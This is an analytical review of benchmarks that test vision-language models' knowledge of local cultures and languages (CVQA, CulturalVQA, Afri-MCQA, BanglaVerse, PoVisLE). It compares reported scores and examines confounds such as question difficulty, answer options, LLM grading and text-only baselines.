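Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, propose a more detailed explanation based on LLaVA-1.5. Models of this type process their input in a stack of layers, and researchers can translate each layer's output into words to see what it represents. Text in other languages had already shifted towards English words in the first five layers, but the image input didn't yield the names of the objects shown until after layer 20. When the team replaced the images with random noise, the early shift towards English hardly changed.

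Du and colleagues infer that the model interprets the foreign-language text before the picture can help. Their evidence on the timing is fairly good, but it doesn't show that the delay causes wrong answers. The model may not need a picture to translate a clear sentence.

Romero and colleagues use Brazil and Mongolia to illustrate the differences between country-language pairs. For Brazil, LLaVA scored 60.7% in English and 51.2% in Portuguese. For Mongolia, it scored 40% in English and 27.6% in Mongolian, which is barely above guessing. Switching from English to the local language lowered the score by about 10 points for Brazil and 12 for Mongolia. The two countries' scores are also 21 points apart in English, so the prompt language can't fully explain the gap between them. LLaVA may have learned less about Mongolia, or the Mongolian annotators may have written harder questions. Chance also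 affects the scores because each pair has only a few hundred questions, as a later section explains.

The two best open models' scores vary by about 15 points across categories. On English prompts, LLaVA ranged from 58.9% on people and everyday life to 44.5% on pop culture, and InstructBLIP ranged from 59.8% on people to 44.4% on food. Romero and colleagues suggest that everyday activities are common in the training data.

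The questions about people may also need less local knowledge. One sample asks what a group is doing, with the options ritual washing, taking a bath, yoga and praying. A model can narrow down the options from the people's hand movements and whether there is water.

Romero and colleagues describe pop culture as difficult across models, but CLIP scored 46.1% on that category in English, above its overall average of 42.7%. A plausible reason is that CLIP was trained on web captions, which often name the celebrity in the picture.

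### What changed when the test changed

Romero and colleagues used the open models to test how much the results depended on where the image came from, whether the prompt named the country, and whether it included answer options.

The source of the image made little difference. LLaVA scored 48.8% on personal photographs and 49.7% on web images with English prompts, and CLIP scored 41.2% and 43.1%. M-CLIP and mBLIP-BLOOMZ did slightly better on personal photographs. If these models had seen many of the web images in training, it didn't help them much. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different subjects. People mostly used their own photographs for food and web images for celebrities.

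Personal photographs also offer less protection now than they did in 2024. The team released the whole dataset in June of that year on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Anyone who trains a newer model on web data could accidentally include CVQA and its correct answers.

Naming the country had a small and inconsistent effect. LLaVA scored 49.6% with the country and 48.3% without it, while mBLIP-mT0 did worse with it, at 31.3% compared with 34.1%. This is a little surprising, because the country eliminates two of the options in questions like the one about Dublin. Either few questions can be narrowed down this way, or these models couldn't use the country name to do it. Romero and colleagues didn't publish the same test for GPT-4o or Gemini, which would have been more likely to use it.

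Removing the options had by far the largest effect, and LLaVA's score fell from 49.6% to 30%. In this version, the model saw the question alone. The team then calculated how likely it was to produce each of the four answers in full, such as "Jakarta" or "Surabaya", and took the most likely one as its choice. For an answer of several words, the calculation multiplies the probabilities:

P(answer) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

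In this setting, the model doesn't have to come up with its own answer, because Romero and colleagues compare only four candidates. They still call the setting open-ended, and MBZUAI describes it as closer to how people really use such models. Guessing gives 25%, so LLaVA's score of 30% means it could barely tell the right answer from the distractors.

The method may also penalize long answers, because each extra word multiplies the answer's score by a number below one. Romero and colleagues don't mention a correction for length. The drop is good evidence that LLaVA relied heavily on seeing the options, but it doesn't measure how often the model would have named the right dish or city without them.

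### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Romero and colleagues warn that comparing scores across countries or languages "might not always be fair". Annotators in some places tended to ask simple questions about what something is, while others asked for deeper knowledge. A low score for one country can therefore mean that its annotators asked harder questions, which is a serious problem for using CVQA to rank countries by how well a model knows them.

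The CVQA paper also lists the lack of an English-centred comparison set as a limitation. English appears only as a translation. The benchmark has no questions from the United States or the United Kingdom, and those from Ireland are in Irish. Suppose American annotators had written 200 questions under the same guidelines. If GPT-4o had scored 90% on them, its 75% average on CVQA would suggest that it knows less about the rest of the world. If it had scored 75% on them too, CVQA's questions would more likely be hard everywhere. The existing data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

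CVQA also covers only a small share of the world's languages and regions, and it has too few questions to train a model. Its country-language pairs can't show differences between cities or age groups.

### Scores published since 2024

No one appears to have published CVQA scores by language for the strongest models of 2026. The most recent results cover models from 2024 and 2025.

GPT-5 is the newest commercial model with a published overall score. It scored 74.7% in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), with a prompt that did not name the country. The paper compares this result with a previous best of 48.7%, which is InstructBLIP's English score without the country. It omits the higher score of GPT-5's predecessor, GPT-4o, which reached 75.4% in 2024 with a prompt that included the country.

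Some of the remaining 25% of questions may have an ambiguous or incorrect answer, such as the one about the year of the Indonesian photograph, so two similar scores don't show that OpenAI's models had stopped learning about local cultures. A human score would help show how much room for improvement is left.

*Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown by language for open models. Its main aim is to adapt a model to South-East Asia, but it also reports scores for several unadapted models. The table below shows five of these models and ten of the 31 languages. The scores appear to be for local-language prompts, because the average of Gemma-3's scores, weighted by the number of questions in each language, matches its overall local-language score.

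| Language | Gemma-3 (27B) | Aya-Vision (32B) | Qwen3-VL (32B) | Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | Molmo (72B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 80.6% | 78.0% | 76.1% | 76.8% | 77.5% |
| Hindi | 80.6% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Swahili | 76.2% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 55.3% | 67.8% |
| Chinese (two countries) | 72.7% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Spanish (seven countries) | 69.3% | 73.3% | 68.2% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
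| Amharic | 62.8% | 29.2% | 42.7% | 36.5% | 45.3% |
| Japanese | 53.2% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Mongolian | 50.3% | 36.0% | 44.2% | 39.1% | 47.8% |
| Igbo | 43.5% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Breton | 43.0% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 37.8% | 35.1% |
| Average of all 31 languages | 65.7% | 60.2% | 58.8% | 59.1% | 60.9% |

Open models have improved since LLaVA-1.5. Across all the questions, Gemma-3 scored 68.0% in English and 66.4% in the local languages, a drop of less than two points, compared with 14 for LLaVA. Its scores are close to Gemini-1.5-Flash's from 2024. Gemma-3 has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and LLaVA-1.5-7B has seven billion, so the improvement could be due to size as well as better training.

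Scores still differ between languages. On local-language prompts, the gap between Brazil and Mongolia was 24 points for LLaVA and is 30 points for Gemma-3, although both countries' scores rose by more than 20 points. The earlier gap was smaller because LLaVA's Mongolian score was close to chance and could hardly have been lower.

The choice of model matters more for some languages than for others. The five models score within five points of each other in Portuguese, but range from 29% to 63% in Amharic. General conclusions about how well open models handle Ethiopia would therefore depend on which ones a researcher tested.

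The low scores on the Japanese questions are harder to explain, because Japanese is one of the best-resourced languages in the world. All five models scored at least 16 points lower on these questions than on the Hindi ones. The Japanese annotators may have asked harder questions, consistent with Romero and colleagues' warning about unequal difficulty.

English scores for smaller models offer another way to separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of the questions. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025), which covers 31 of the 39 pairs, reports that Llama-3.2-11B scored 75.5% on the Romanian questions in English, 73.1% on the South Korean ones and 36.3% on the Breton ones. Cahyawijaya and colleagues report 58.9%, 59.7% and 34.6% for the same model and languages. The two teams may have used different prompts, so the exact differences are unreliable.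 Even so, translating the Breton questions into English evidently doesn't make them easy. Either Llama-3.2-11B contains little information about their subjects, or the questions are unusually difficult.

Some of the low scores may also reflect problems with the test procedure. On SEA-VQA, another multiple-choice dataset that Cahyawijaya and colleagues used, Gemma-3 scored 0% for Laos, while Aya-Vision scored 46% and Qwen3-VL 64%. A model that knew nothing about Laos should still guess some answers correctly, so the zero suggests that Gemma-3 gave its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. On CVQA itself, the 12-billion-parameter model Pixtral scored 22.9% in Bulgarian, slightly below chance. Researchers should check a model's replies before treating a very low score as evidence that it lacks cultural knowledge.

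Some smaller models still score around 50% or lower. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for vision-language models built on existing language models and trained without CVQA data. Those based on LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 44% to 45%, and those based on LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 48% to 49%. Training on multilingual instead of English-only data changed the scores by about one percentage point at most. The paper suggests that the capacity of the underlying language model matters more for CVQA than multilingual training does. The results fit that explanation, but the two language models may also differ in what they learned before vision training.

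## Locally written tests with open answers, speech and dialects

CVQA's questions are written in a standard form of each language and come with four answer options. Outside a test, someone who photographs an unfamiliar dish has no list of possible names, many African languages are more often spoken than written, and a family in Sylhet may talk about food in the local dialect rather than in standard Bangla. Three other datasets also rely on local people to write the questions, but each differs from CVQA in one of these ways. CulturalVQA has no answer options, Afri-MCQA adds spoken questions, and BanglaVerse puts the same questions into five dialects.

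### CulturalVQA's images and annotators

Awal and colleagues chose their 11 countries using the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey whose organisers sort countries into broad cultural groups. Five of the countries (Turkey, Iran, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Rwanda) belong to the "African-Islamic" group, which the team deliberately overrepresented because other datasets neglect it. The rest are China, Germany, the United States, Canada, Brazil and India. The groups helped the team choose a varied set of countries, but they are too broad to treat as single cultures. The African-Islamic group, for example, includes both Iran and Rwanda, which is mostly Christian.

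The images come from the web pages used to build CANDLE, a collection of 1.1 million statements about the world's cultures. The team removed very small images, banners and logos, then used CLIP to score how well each remaining image matched its statement. They set the cut-off score by checking images for 200 statements by hand, and 92% of the images that passed were relevant. Annotators could still skip irrelevant or unfamiliar images, and they rejected 19.64% of all the images they saw.

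All the pages were in English, so the images are skewed towards things that people write about in English. Awal and colleagues suspect that pages in other languages would have included rarer subjects.

The team had first tried using GPT-4 instead of people to write the questions. By March 2024 they had a version covering 12 countries, with questions GPT-4 had written from the CANDLE statements, captions and lists of objects in the images. GPT-4 then scored above 90% on the questions for India, Germany and Poland, and weaker open models scored almost as high. The team found that most of the questions required only a rough look at the picture and little cultural knowledge. On the final, human-written questions, GPT-4o scored 70% for India and 62% for Germany. The two versions differ in more than who wrote the questions, but the lower scores support the decision to start again with human writers.

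Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had almost no willing workers outside the United States, Canada, India and Brazil, so the team recruited annotators from other countries through Masakhane and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Each country had four to 11 annotators, all natives or residents of at least 18 years.

Annotators had to write a question that needed both the image and knowledge of their culture and had a single correct answer. They could open a box with background information from CANDLE only if they didn't already know the subject. Everything is in English because Awal and colleagues wanted to test cultural knowledge separately from language knowledge.

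Other annotators from the same country then answered the 2,378 questions, giving each one to five answers, for a total of 7,206. The answers average fewer than two words. Annotators used English words for things that exist everywhere and local names for local things, such as "naan" instead of "Indian bread". About 37% of the questions are about food, and 44% are about rituals and traditions, compared with 13% in CVQA by the team's count.

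### Grading answers with a language model

A model that answers in its own words may write "storyteller" where the annotators wrote "Naghali". A program that looks for identical words would mark this wrong, and so might a strict human. Awal and colleagues left the decision to GPT-4, using a method called LAVE, which works as follows:

1. The model being tested receives the image and the question, with an instruction to give a precise and culturally specific answer of one to three words.
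2. GPT-4 receives the question, the annotators' answers and the model's answer, with an instruction to judge them as an expert cultural anthropologist.
3. GPT-4 gives a rating of 1 if the answer is incorrect, irrelevant or imprecise, or 2 if it is correct and precise, and explains its choice.
4. The model's score is the share of its answers that received a 2.

The grading prompt doesn't include the image, so GPT-4 relies on the annotators' answers and its training data. If a valid synonym is missing from both, a correct answer gets no credit.

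People agreed with these grades 79% of the time for GPT-4o's answers, 76% for those of InternVL-1.5, an open model, and 73% for Gemini's. With that much disagreement, another grader could easily have reversed the order of models with close average scores, such as Gemini-Pro-Vision (53.0%) and Claude 3.5 (51.7%).

Five people rated answers to the Indian questions on a five-point scale, with separate grades for answers that were correct but not precise and correct but not culturally specific. Where their ratings differed from GPT-4's, theirs seem to have been mostly more generous. GPT-4's passes corresponded closely to the top grade alone, so CulturalVQA scores are best read as the share of fully correct answers. It would also help to know how often people and GPT-4 agreed for each country, because GPT-4's grading could widen the gap between Rwanda and Canada if it recognizes fewer Rwandan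 synonyms than Canadian ones.

### CulturalVQA scores from 2024

The table gives the 2024 results for GPT-4o, the strongest commercial model in the test, and InternVL-1.5, the open model with the highest average.

| Country | GPT-4o | InternVL-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76.4% | 52.5% |
| Canada | 72.0% | 67.5% |
| India | 69.7% | 53.9% |
| United States | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| China | 65.2% | 53.0% |
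| Germany | 61.5% | 48.7% |
| Turkey | 59.9% | 41.4% |
| Iran | 57.4% | 30.4% |
| Ethiopia | 56.4% | 26.6% |
| Rwanda | 46.4% | 28.7% |
| Nigeria | 43.3% | 33.9% |
| Average | 61.4% | 46.2% |

Awal and colleagues give GPT-4o's range of scores as 43% to 72%, which omits its high score on Brazil. That score may be partly because many Brazilian questions needed only a coarse look at the picture.

On North America (Canada and the United States), GPT-4o and InternVL-1.5 both averaged 69%. On the three countries in sub-Saharan Africa, GPT-4o averaged 49% and InternVL-1.5 averaged 30%. The gap between the regions was about 21 points for GPT-4o and 40 for InternVL-1.5. Harder questions could explain why both models did worse on the African countries, but both answered the same questions, so difficulty can't easily explain why InternVL-1.5's gap was nearly twice as large. InternVL-1.5 probably knew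 less about these countries.

Training on many languages didn't solve the problem. mBLIP, a multilingual version of the English model BLIP-2, averaged 24.5%, compared with 36.4% for BLIP-2. The two models are built on different language models, so the multilingual training may not be the cause of the lower score.

The paper contradicts itself about clothing. Its abstract and conclusion list clothing with rituals and traditions as subjects that models handle well, but its introduction lists clothing with food and drink as a weakness of commercial models. Neither general statement is right, because the results varied by model. Clothing was a weakness of GPT-4o, which scored about 55% on it and about 63% on rituals, its best subject. For InternVL-1.5, clothing was the best subject.

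On questions about clothing, GPT-4o scored 77% for identifying the region a piece came from, 60% for naming it and 40% for the customs associated with it. On questions about traditions, it scored 82% for celebrations and 57% for beliefs and customs. Some of the celebrations are known almost everywhere, such as Christmas, which is the answer to a sample question about the holiday season when the items in a picture are popular. The lowest scores were for taste, which a photograph doesn't show.

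Awal and colleagues also checked whether InternVL-1.5 did best on the subjects that appeared most often in its training data. They searched for the benchmark's answers in a sample of 1.3 million entries from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. After they adjusted for the number of answers in each subject, food made up 47% of the matches and clothing less than 7%. Yet InternVL-1.5 did better on clothing than on food, so how often a word appears in training captions is evidently a poor guide to what a model can answer about a picture.

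### Afri-MCQA: fifteen languages in writing and speech

CulturalVQA covers three countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and its questions there are all in English. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) has about 7,500 questions in 15 languages from 12 countries. Three of the languages are from Nigeria (Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba) and two are from Ethiopia (Amharic and Oromo). The other ten countries have one each: Twi (Ghana), Chichewa (Malawi), Kikuyu (Kenya), Kinyarwanda (Rwanda), Luganda (Uganda), Setswana (Botswana), Somali (Somalia), Tigrinya (Eritrea), Sesotho (Lesotho) and Zulu (South Africa).

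Aji and Solorio, who worked on CVQA, also worked on this project. The annotators followed an extended version of CVQA's guidelines, which calls for harder questions than CVQA's, including some that take several steps. They wrote everything in both English and the African language. In one sample, the image shows a chief executive and the question is which brand he leads, with the options Nando's, Shoprite, Woolworths and Checkers. To answer without guessing, a model has to recognise the man and know his job.

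Tonja and colleagues used Upwork, a freelancing website, to hire native speakers who lived in the country. Candidates wrote 50 trial questions, and those who passed wrote about 450 more. A language coordinator, also an experienced native speaker, reviewed everything. The paper's table of annotators lists one person for each language, so the Hausa questions, for example, largely reflect one woman's view of what is worth asking about the places she knows best.

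The annotators also recorded themselves reading the questions and options in the African language and, except for Sesotho and Zulu, in English. The guidelines require them to read the correct answer first every time. Anyone who uses the recordings therefore has to shuffle the options, or a model could score 100% by always choosing the first.

The models answered every question twice, once by choosing from the four options and once by writing a short answer, which GPT-4o-mini graded. The written version is a stricter test than CVQA's "open-ended" setting, in which the model only had to rank four candidate answers. The table shows the average scores of three models from 2025 when the prompt named the country.

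| Question | Gemini-2.5 Pro | Gemma-3n (4B) | Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written English, with options | 78.7% | 55.2% | 50.7% |
| Written African language, with options | 76.3% | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Spoken English, with options | 81.6% | 38.6% | 48.7% |
| Spoken African language, with options | 73.4% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| Written English, open | 37.8% | 23.5% | 13.6% |
| Written African language, open | 38.4% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
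| Spoken English, open | 45.2% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Spoken African language, open | 66.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |

Removing the options cut Gemini's score on written English questions from 78.7% to 37.8%. Lucky guesses account for only a little of this. If Gemini had known some answers and guessed at random on the rest, a score of 78.7% would mean that it knew 72% of them:

known share = (score − 25%) / (100% − 25%)

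The remaining 34 points must have other causes. Including the right name among the options may help a model select an answer it couldn't have produced unaided, and distractors can be easy to rule out even when a model couldn't otherwise answer the question. Grading in the open version may also be too strict, because an annotator's single answer doesn't cover every acceptable wording. However, bilingual speakers checked a sample of 50 open answers per language, allowing for valid alternatives, and Tonja and colleagues report the same general pattern in eight languages, so strict grading probably doesn't explain the whole drop either.

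On written questions, Gemini did almost as well in the African languages as in English. Well over half of its small average drop comes from Sesotho, where its score fell from 87.6% in English to 65.4%. The two small open models had much larger drops. Size alone didn't help much, since Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters scored 43.6% on the written multiple-choice questions in African languages, only two points more than the much smaller Gemma-3n.

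Gemini's score of 66.1% on open questions spoken in African languages looks wrong. It scored only 38.4% on the same questions as text, and it is hard to see why audio would help so much. When the prompt didn't name the country, its score on the spoken questions was 32.1%, although leaving out the country changed its average by less than four points in every other row of the table. Gemma-3n's score also fell without the country, from 14.8% to 4.6%. The lower figures are safer to use, and they fit the paper's statement that small models scored close to zero on these questions.

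### Did the models understand the question?

A model may answer a question in Kikuyu wrongly because it lacks the cultural knowledge or because it handles Kikuyu poorly. To tell these causes apart, Tonja and colleagues also gave the models some easier language tasks with no cultural content.

For speech, they asked the models to name the language in a recording and to write down what the speaker said. Gemini named the language correctly almost every time. The Qwen models did so only 2% to 4% of the time, which is no better than picking one of the 15 languages at random. The usual measure for the second task is the word error rate:

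word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

The open models had word error rates from 85% to more than 100%. The rate can exceed 100% when a model adds many words that nobody said. A model that gets nearly every word wrong can't tell what was asked, so its near-zero scores on spoken questions don't measure its knowledge of African cultures.

For written language, the team used two existing tests in English and African languages. AfriXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and AfriMMLU has general-knowledge questions with four options. When the language changed from English to African languages, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score fell from 81.1% to 34.3% on AfriXNLI, from 73.8% to 36.1% on AfriMMLU, and from 49.8% to 31.3% on Afri-MCQA. Because the drops were larger on the two language tests, Tonja and colleagues conclude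 that understanding the language is the main limitation.

The conclusion may be right, but comparing the drops is a poor way to reach it. Qwen started much lower on Afri-MCQA, so it had less to lose before it reached the level of guessing. A fairer comparison is the share of its above-chance score that it lost:

share lost = (English score − African-language score) / (English score − 25%)

This gives 75% for Afri-MCQA and 77% for AfriMMLU. Changing the language lowered Qwen's scores by about the same proportion on cultural and general questions. We would expect this if the same weakness in reading African languages caused both drops, and it supports the team's conclusion better than the raw numbers do.

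But language can't explain the English scores. In English, Qwen answered 74% of AfriMMLU's questions correctly but only 50% of Afri-MCQA's. Tonja and colleagues take this to mean that open models have general knowledge but lack knowledge of Africa. That is plausible, although Afri-MCQA also requires the model to interpret a photograph, and its writers were told to make the questions complex. Like CVQA, Afri-MCQA has no comparison set from a Western country, so it can't show how much of the 24-point difference is specific to Africa.

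The team also checked whether models did worse on Afri-MCQA in the languages where they did worse on the language tests. The correlations were mostly weak, and none was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.64, for Gemma-3n and AfriXNLI (p = 0.065). The comparison covered too few languages to show whether the scores are related.

### BanglaVerse: the same picture in five dialects

Afri-MCQA, like most of these datasets, treats each language as uniform. Bangla has more than 200 million speakers, and some of its regional varieties differ so much from the standard language that linguists often classify them as separate languages. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer the same questions about the same pictures in the dialects of Barishal, Chittagong, Noakhali, Rangpur and Sylhet.

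The BanglaVerse dataset has 1,152 images in nine domains: culture, food, history, media and films, national achievements, nature, personalities, politics and sports. Five of the authors, all native Bangla speakers, selected the images from a pool of 2,019 and wrote a caption and usually two four-option questions for each. Four of them were undergraduates in data science. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

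Some of the questions need little local knowledge. One shows a farmer with oxen and asks what work they are doing. The answer is ploughing, and the wrong options are threshing, storing grain and preparing cattle feed. Other questions ask about politicians, writers and films that few people outside Bangladesh would recognise.

People wrote only the standard Bangla version. Gemini-2.5-Flash translated it into English, Hindi and Urdu. To convert it into the five dialects, the team trained a small language model on pairs of standard and dialect sentences. The paper's total of 32,247 "artifacts" includes every image, caption and question in all nine varieties, so it greatly overstates the amount of original material.

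Native speakers of each dialect checked the results, and three of the authors checked the other languages. They looked at 90 samples per variety and judged 92.6% of all samples flawless, 5.6% acceptable with small changes, and 1.9% inaccurate. On a separate set of sentences, the converter's Chittagong output differed from the human-written version in 68% of the words. Many of these differences may be harmless, since people can say or spell the same thing in more than one way.

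Using dialects instead of standard Bangla changed the models' scores on the questions only slightly. The table compares each model's average score in standard Bangla with its average across the five dialects. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored the captions from 0 to 100.

| Model | Questions, standard | Questions, dialects | Captions, standard | Captions, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 64.8% | 63.1% | 53.9 | 43.4 |
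| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.2% | 58.9% | 56.2 | 41.4 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 60.0% | 57.1% | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 50.1% | 48.2% | 46.1 | 39.0 |

When the questions were in dialect, accuracy fell by an average of 1.95 points across the six models and nine domains. The drop is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0002) because it was fairly consistent across models and domains. But about 2% of the checked samples of machine-generated dialect text were inaccurate, and such errors could account for some of the drop. The evidence that dialect itself lowers these models' accuracy on written questions is therefore quite weak.

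Caption scores fell more, by 7 to 15 points for most models. Sayeedi and colleagues interpret this as a failure to retain cultural meaning when the input is in dialect. However, their basic caption prompt contains only the image and the name of the variety to write in, with no dialect text. A model that recognised everything in the picture could still lose points by writing in standard Bangla or poor Sylheti. The drop is good evidence that models write poorly in dialects, but not that they understand less about the picture.

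The judge adds further uncertainty. Bangla experts reviewed 100 of Gemini's judgements and found them reliable, but all 100 concerned standard Bangla. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, mostly ranked the dialect captions in a similar order, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.79. Both models could still misjudge Noakhali, so a review by dialect speakers would be more convincing.

Changing the language had a larger effect than changing the dialect. The six models' average accuracy was 59.4% in English, 57.4% in Bangla, 54.0% in Hindi and 50.1% in Urdu. Gemma-3 (27B) scored ten points lower in Urdu than in Bangla. The pictures were the same in every language, so the differences must come from the translations or from how well the models handle each language. Five of the six models did better in English than in the language of the people who wrote the questions.

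### Recognising a dish and recognising a film star

In BanglaVerse, the subject of the question mattered far more than its language or dialect. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models averaged 77% on food, 59% on personalities, 45% on politics and 34% on media and films. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a lack of cultural knowledge rather than a failure to see what is in the picture.

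The ranking only partly supports the researchers. They labelled nature as visually concrete, but the models averaged 52% on it, less than on history or personalities. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores on politics could come from answer options that are easy to confuse.

Answers to questions about people can also be hard to interpret. In one example, GPT-4.1-mini described the novelist Hasan Azizul Haque as an elderly man with glasses in front of a bookshelf. Sayeedi and colleagues count this as a failure to recognise a well-known person. It may be, but developers train some commercial models not to identify people from their faces, and such a model would give the same description whether or not it could recognise him. Asking about his books by name would show whether the model had information about him.

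Of 200 outputs reviewed in standard Bangla and English, 94 had notable errors. In 43% of those, the model mistook a local thing for something else, and in 31% it described the picture but left out its cultural content. Another 15% showed political or social bias, and in 12% the model replied in the wrong language. Gemma-3 (27B) described fuchka, a street snack, as a delicious Indian street food with a drink, recognising the kind of food but not naming it.

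Changing the prompt helped in some cases. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised average accuracy from 55.3% to 58.4%, and GPT-4.1-mini improved from 58.9% to 68.1%. Reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned, so at least some of the earlier errors were not due to missing knowledge. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered the average to 52.2%. Awal and colleagues also had mixed results when they gave GPT-4o one example from each of their 11 countries. Its scores rose for Germany, Ethiopia and Nigeria but fell or barely changed for Brazil, China, India and Rwanda.

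### Comparing conditions and comparing places

The most reliable results from these datasets come from asking the same questions in two ways. Gemma-3n, for example, scores 55% on a set of questions in English and 42% on the same set in African languages. Since the questions are the same, the lower score can't be due to more obscure subjects. The same reasoning applies when comparing written with spoken questions, or questions with and without answer options. Translation errors and grading can still affect the scores, but researchers can check those.

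Scores for different places have no such control. In Afri-MCQA, even the ranking of languages changes with the test format. With written English questions and four options, Gemini scored 76.1% on the Ethiopian questions from the Amharic set, the twelfth highest of the 15 scores. Without options, it scored 60.2%, the highest. On the questions from Lesotho, it fell from second place with 87.6% to thirteenth with 25.7%. Neither ranking is good evidence that Gemini knows more about one country than the other. The annotator for Lesotho may have written distractors that were easy to rule out, or answers that are hard to match word for word.

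Scores can also differ a good deal between sets from the same country. On written multiple-choice questions in English, Gemma-3 (27B) scored 62.5% on the Hausa set, 55.2% on the Yoruba set and 49.8% on the Igbo set, all from Nigeria. Gemini's scores on the three sets were within about three points of each other. Gemma may know less about Igbo culture than about Hausa culture, but each language had only one question writer, so the gap may instead come from differences between the writers.

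Having several writers doesn't help much if they produce few questions. All the German scores in CulturalVQA are multiples of 1/39, so the German set probably has only 39 questions. If so, one more correct answer would raise a model's score by 2.6 points, and GPT-4o, which scores five points higher on Germany than on Ethiopia, would lose that advantage by missing two more German questions.

A second writer for each language would make the comparison between places more informative. Two Hausa speakers and two Igbo speakers could each write a set of questions under the same instructions, without seeing each other's work. If a model's scores differed as much between the two Hausa sets as between the Hausa and Igbo sets, we could learn little about the model from the difference between the languages. If its scores were similar within each language but still differed between Hausa and Igbo, the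 choice of writer would be a much less likely explanation for the gap.

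## Experiments that remove the image, reword the question or change the options

Researchers can change the picture, the wording or the answer options one at a time, as they did with language and dialect in the last section's comparisons. The results help show whether a model that misnames a dish failed to recognise it, never learned its name or misread the question.

### The score without the picture

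The simplest change is to withhold the image. The model's score on the question alone is a text-only baseline, and the difference between the two scores is the image's contribution:

image's contribution = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the image contributes to correct answers, using 540 images from general, non-cultural benchmarks. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

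Singla and colleagues also had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions about each image. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 69% on the original questions to 42% on the hardest new ones. The new questions changed more than the wording, since they could ask about smaller details of the same image or need more steps of reasoning. Human reviewers also had to correct 43% of Gemini's answers to the hardest questions, and without those corrections many models would have had correct answers marked wrong.

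Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, withheld the image in a test of knowledge about Poland. Their dataset, PoVisLE, has 1,117 images and 2,366 human-written questions in Polish, on subjects from cuisine and paintings to regional dialects. One example in the guidelines shows a man and asks which sport his wife is known for. To answer, a model has to recognise the man, know who his wife is and recall her sport.

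The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the highest-scoring model, in a mode where it reasons before answering. When the question was removed, the prompt still included the options for multiple-choice items and an instruction to answer yes or no for yes/no items.

| Type of question | Image and question | Question, no image | Image, no question | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65.9% | 29.1% | 56.0% | 0.4% |
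| Yes/no | 83.9% | 54.2% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Open-ended | 64.5% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of the three | 71.4% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 16.8% |

The model scored 71.4 with the image and 31.8 without it, a difference of 39.6 points. Without the image it was still 15 points above chance, compared with about 55 points with the image, so it kept roughly a quarter of its above-chance score.

The chance level for multiple choice is so low because Kołos and colleagues rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position, and counted a question as correct only if the model was right every time. A model that guessed independently each time would get a four-option question right with a probability of (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%.

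However, a model doesn't guess afresh in each rotation. If it always picks the most famous name on the list, it will pick that name in every rotation and be right about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B both scored 24% on multiple choice without the image, which is consistent with this habit. The 12% on open-ended questions is better evidence that the wording sometimes gives the answer away, because those questions have no list of options.

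Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest image contribution, 48 points, although its full score was lower than Qwen's. Without the image, it scored 4% on multiple choice and 1% on open-ended questions. It may have declined to answer when the image was missing, which counts as wrong. The image's contribution therefore depends partly on how often a model guesses.

The text-only scores are also low partly because Kołos and colleagues tested draft questions on models without the images, then rewrote or removed the ones the models answered correctly. They chose these models from the ones they later evaluated. The low scores show that the editing worked, but not how often models can answer unscreened questions without the image.

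### Choosing an option without the question

Removing the question had a surprisingly small effect on multiple-choice scores. Across the six model configurations in this experiment, scores fell by five to 17 points, to between 40% and 56%. Qwen3.5-397B still chose the right option 56% of the time, only ten points less than with the question.

The options often reveal what the question is. CVQA's sample photograph of statues in Dublin comes with the options Dublin, Paris, Cork and Berlin, which are enough to show that the question is about the city. A model still has to recognise the statues, so a correct choice can reflect knowledge of Dublin, but it doesn't show that the model understood the question.

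The question about the man's wife, by contrast, tests whether a model can follow a chain of facts, which it can't skip by matching the options to the picture. If the photograph showed a footballer and the options were four sports, a model that wasn't given the question would probably choose football to match the picture, although the question is about his wife.

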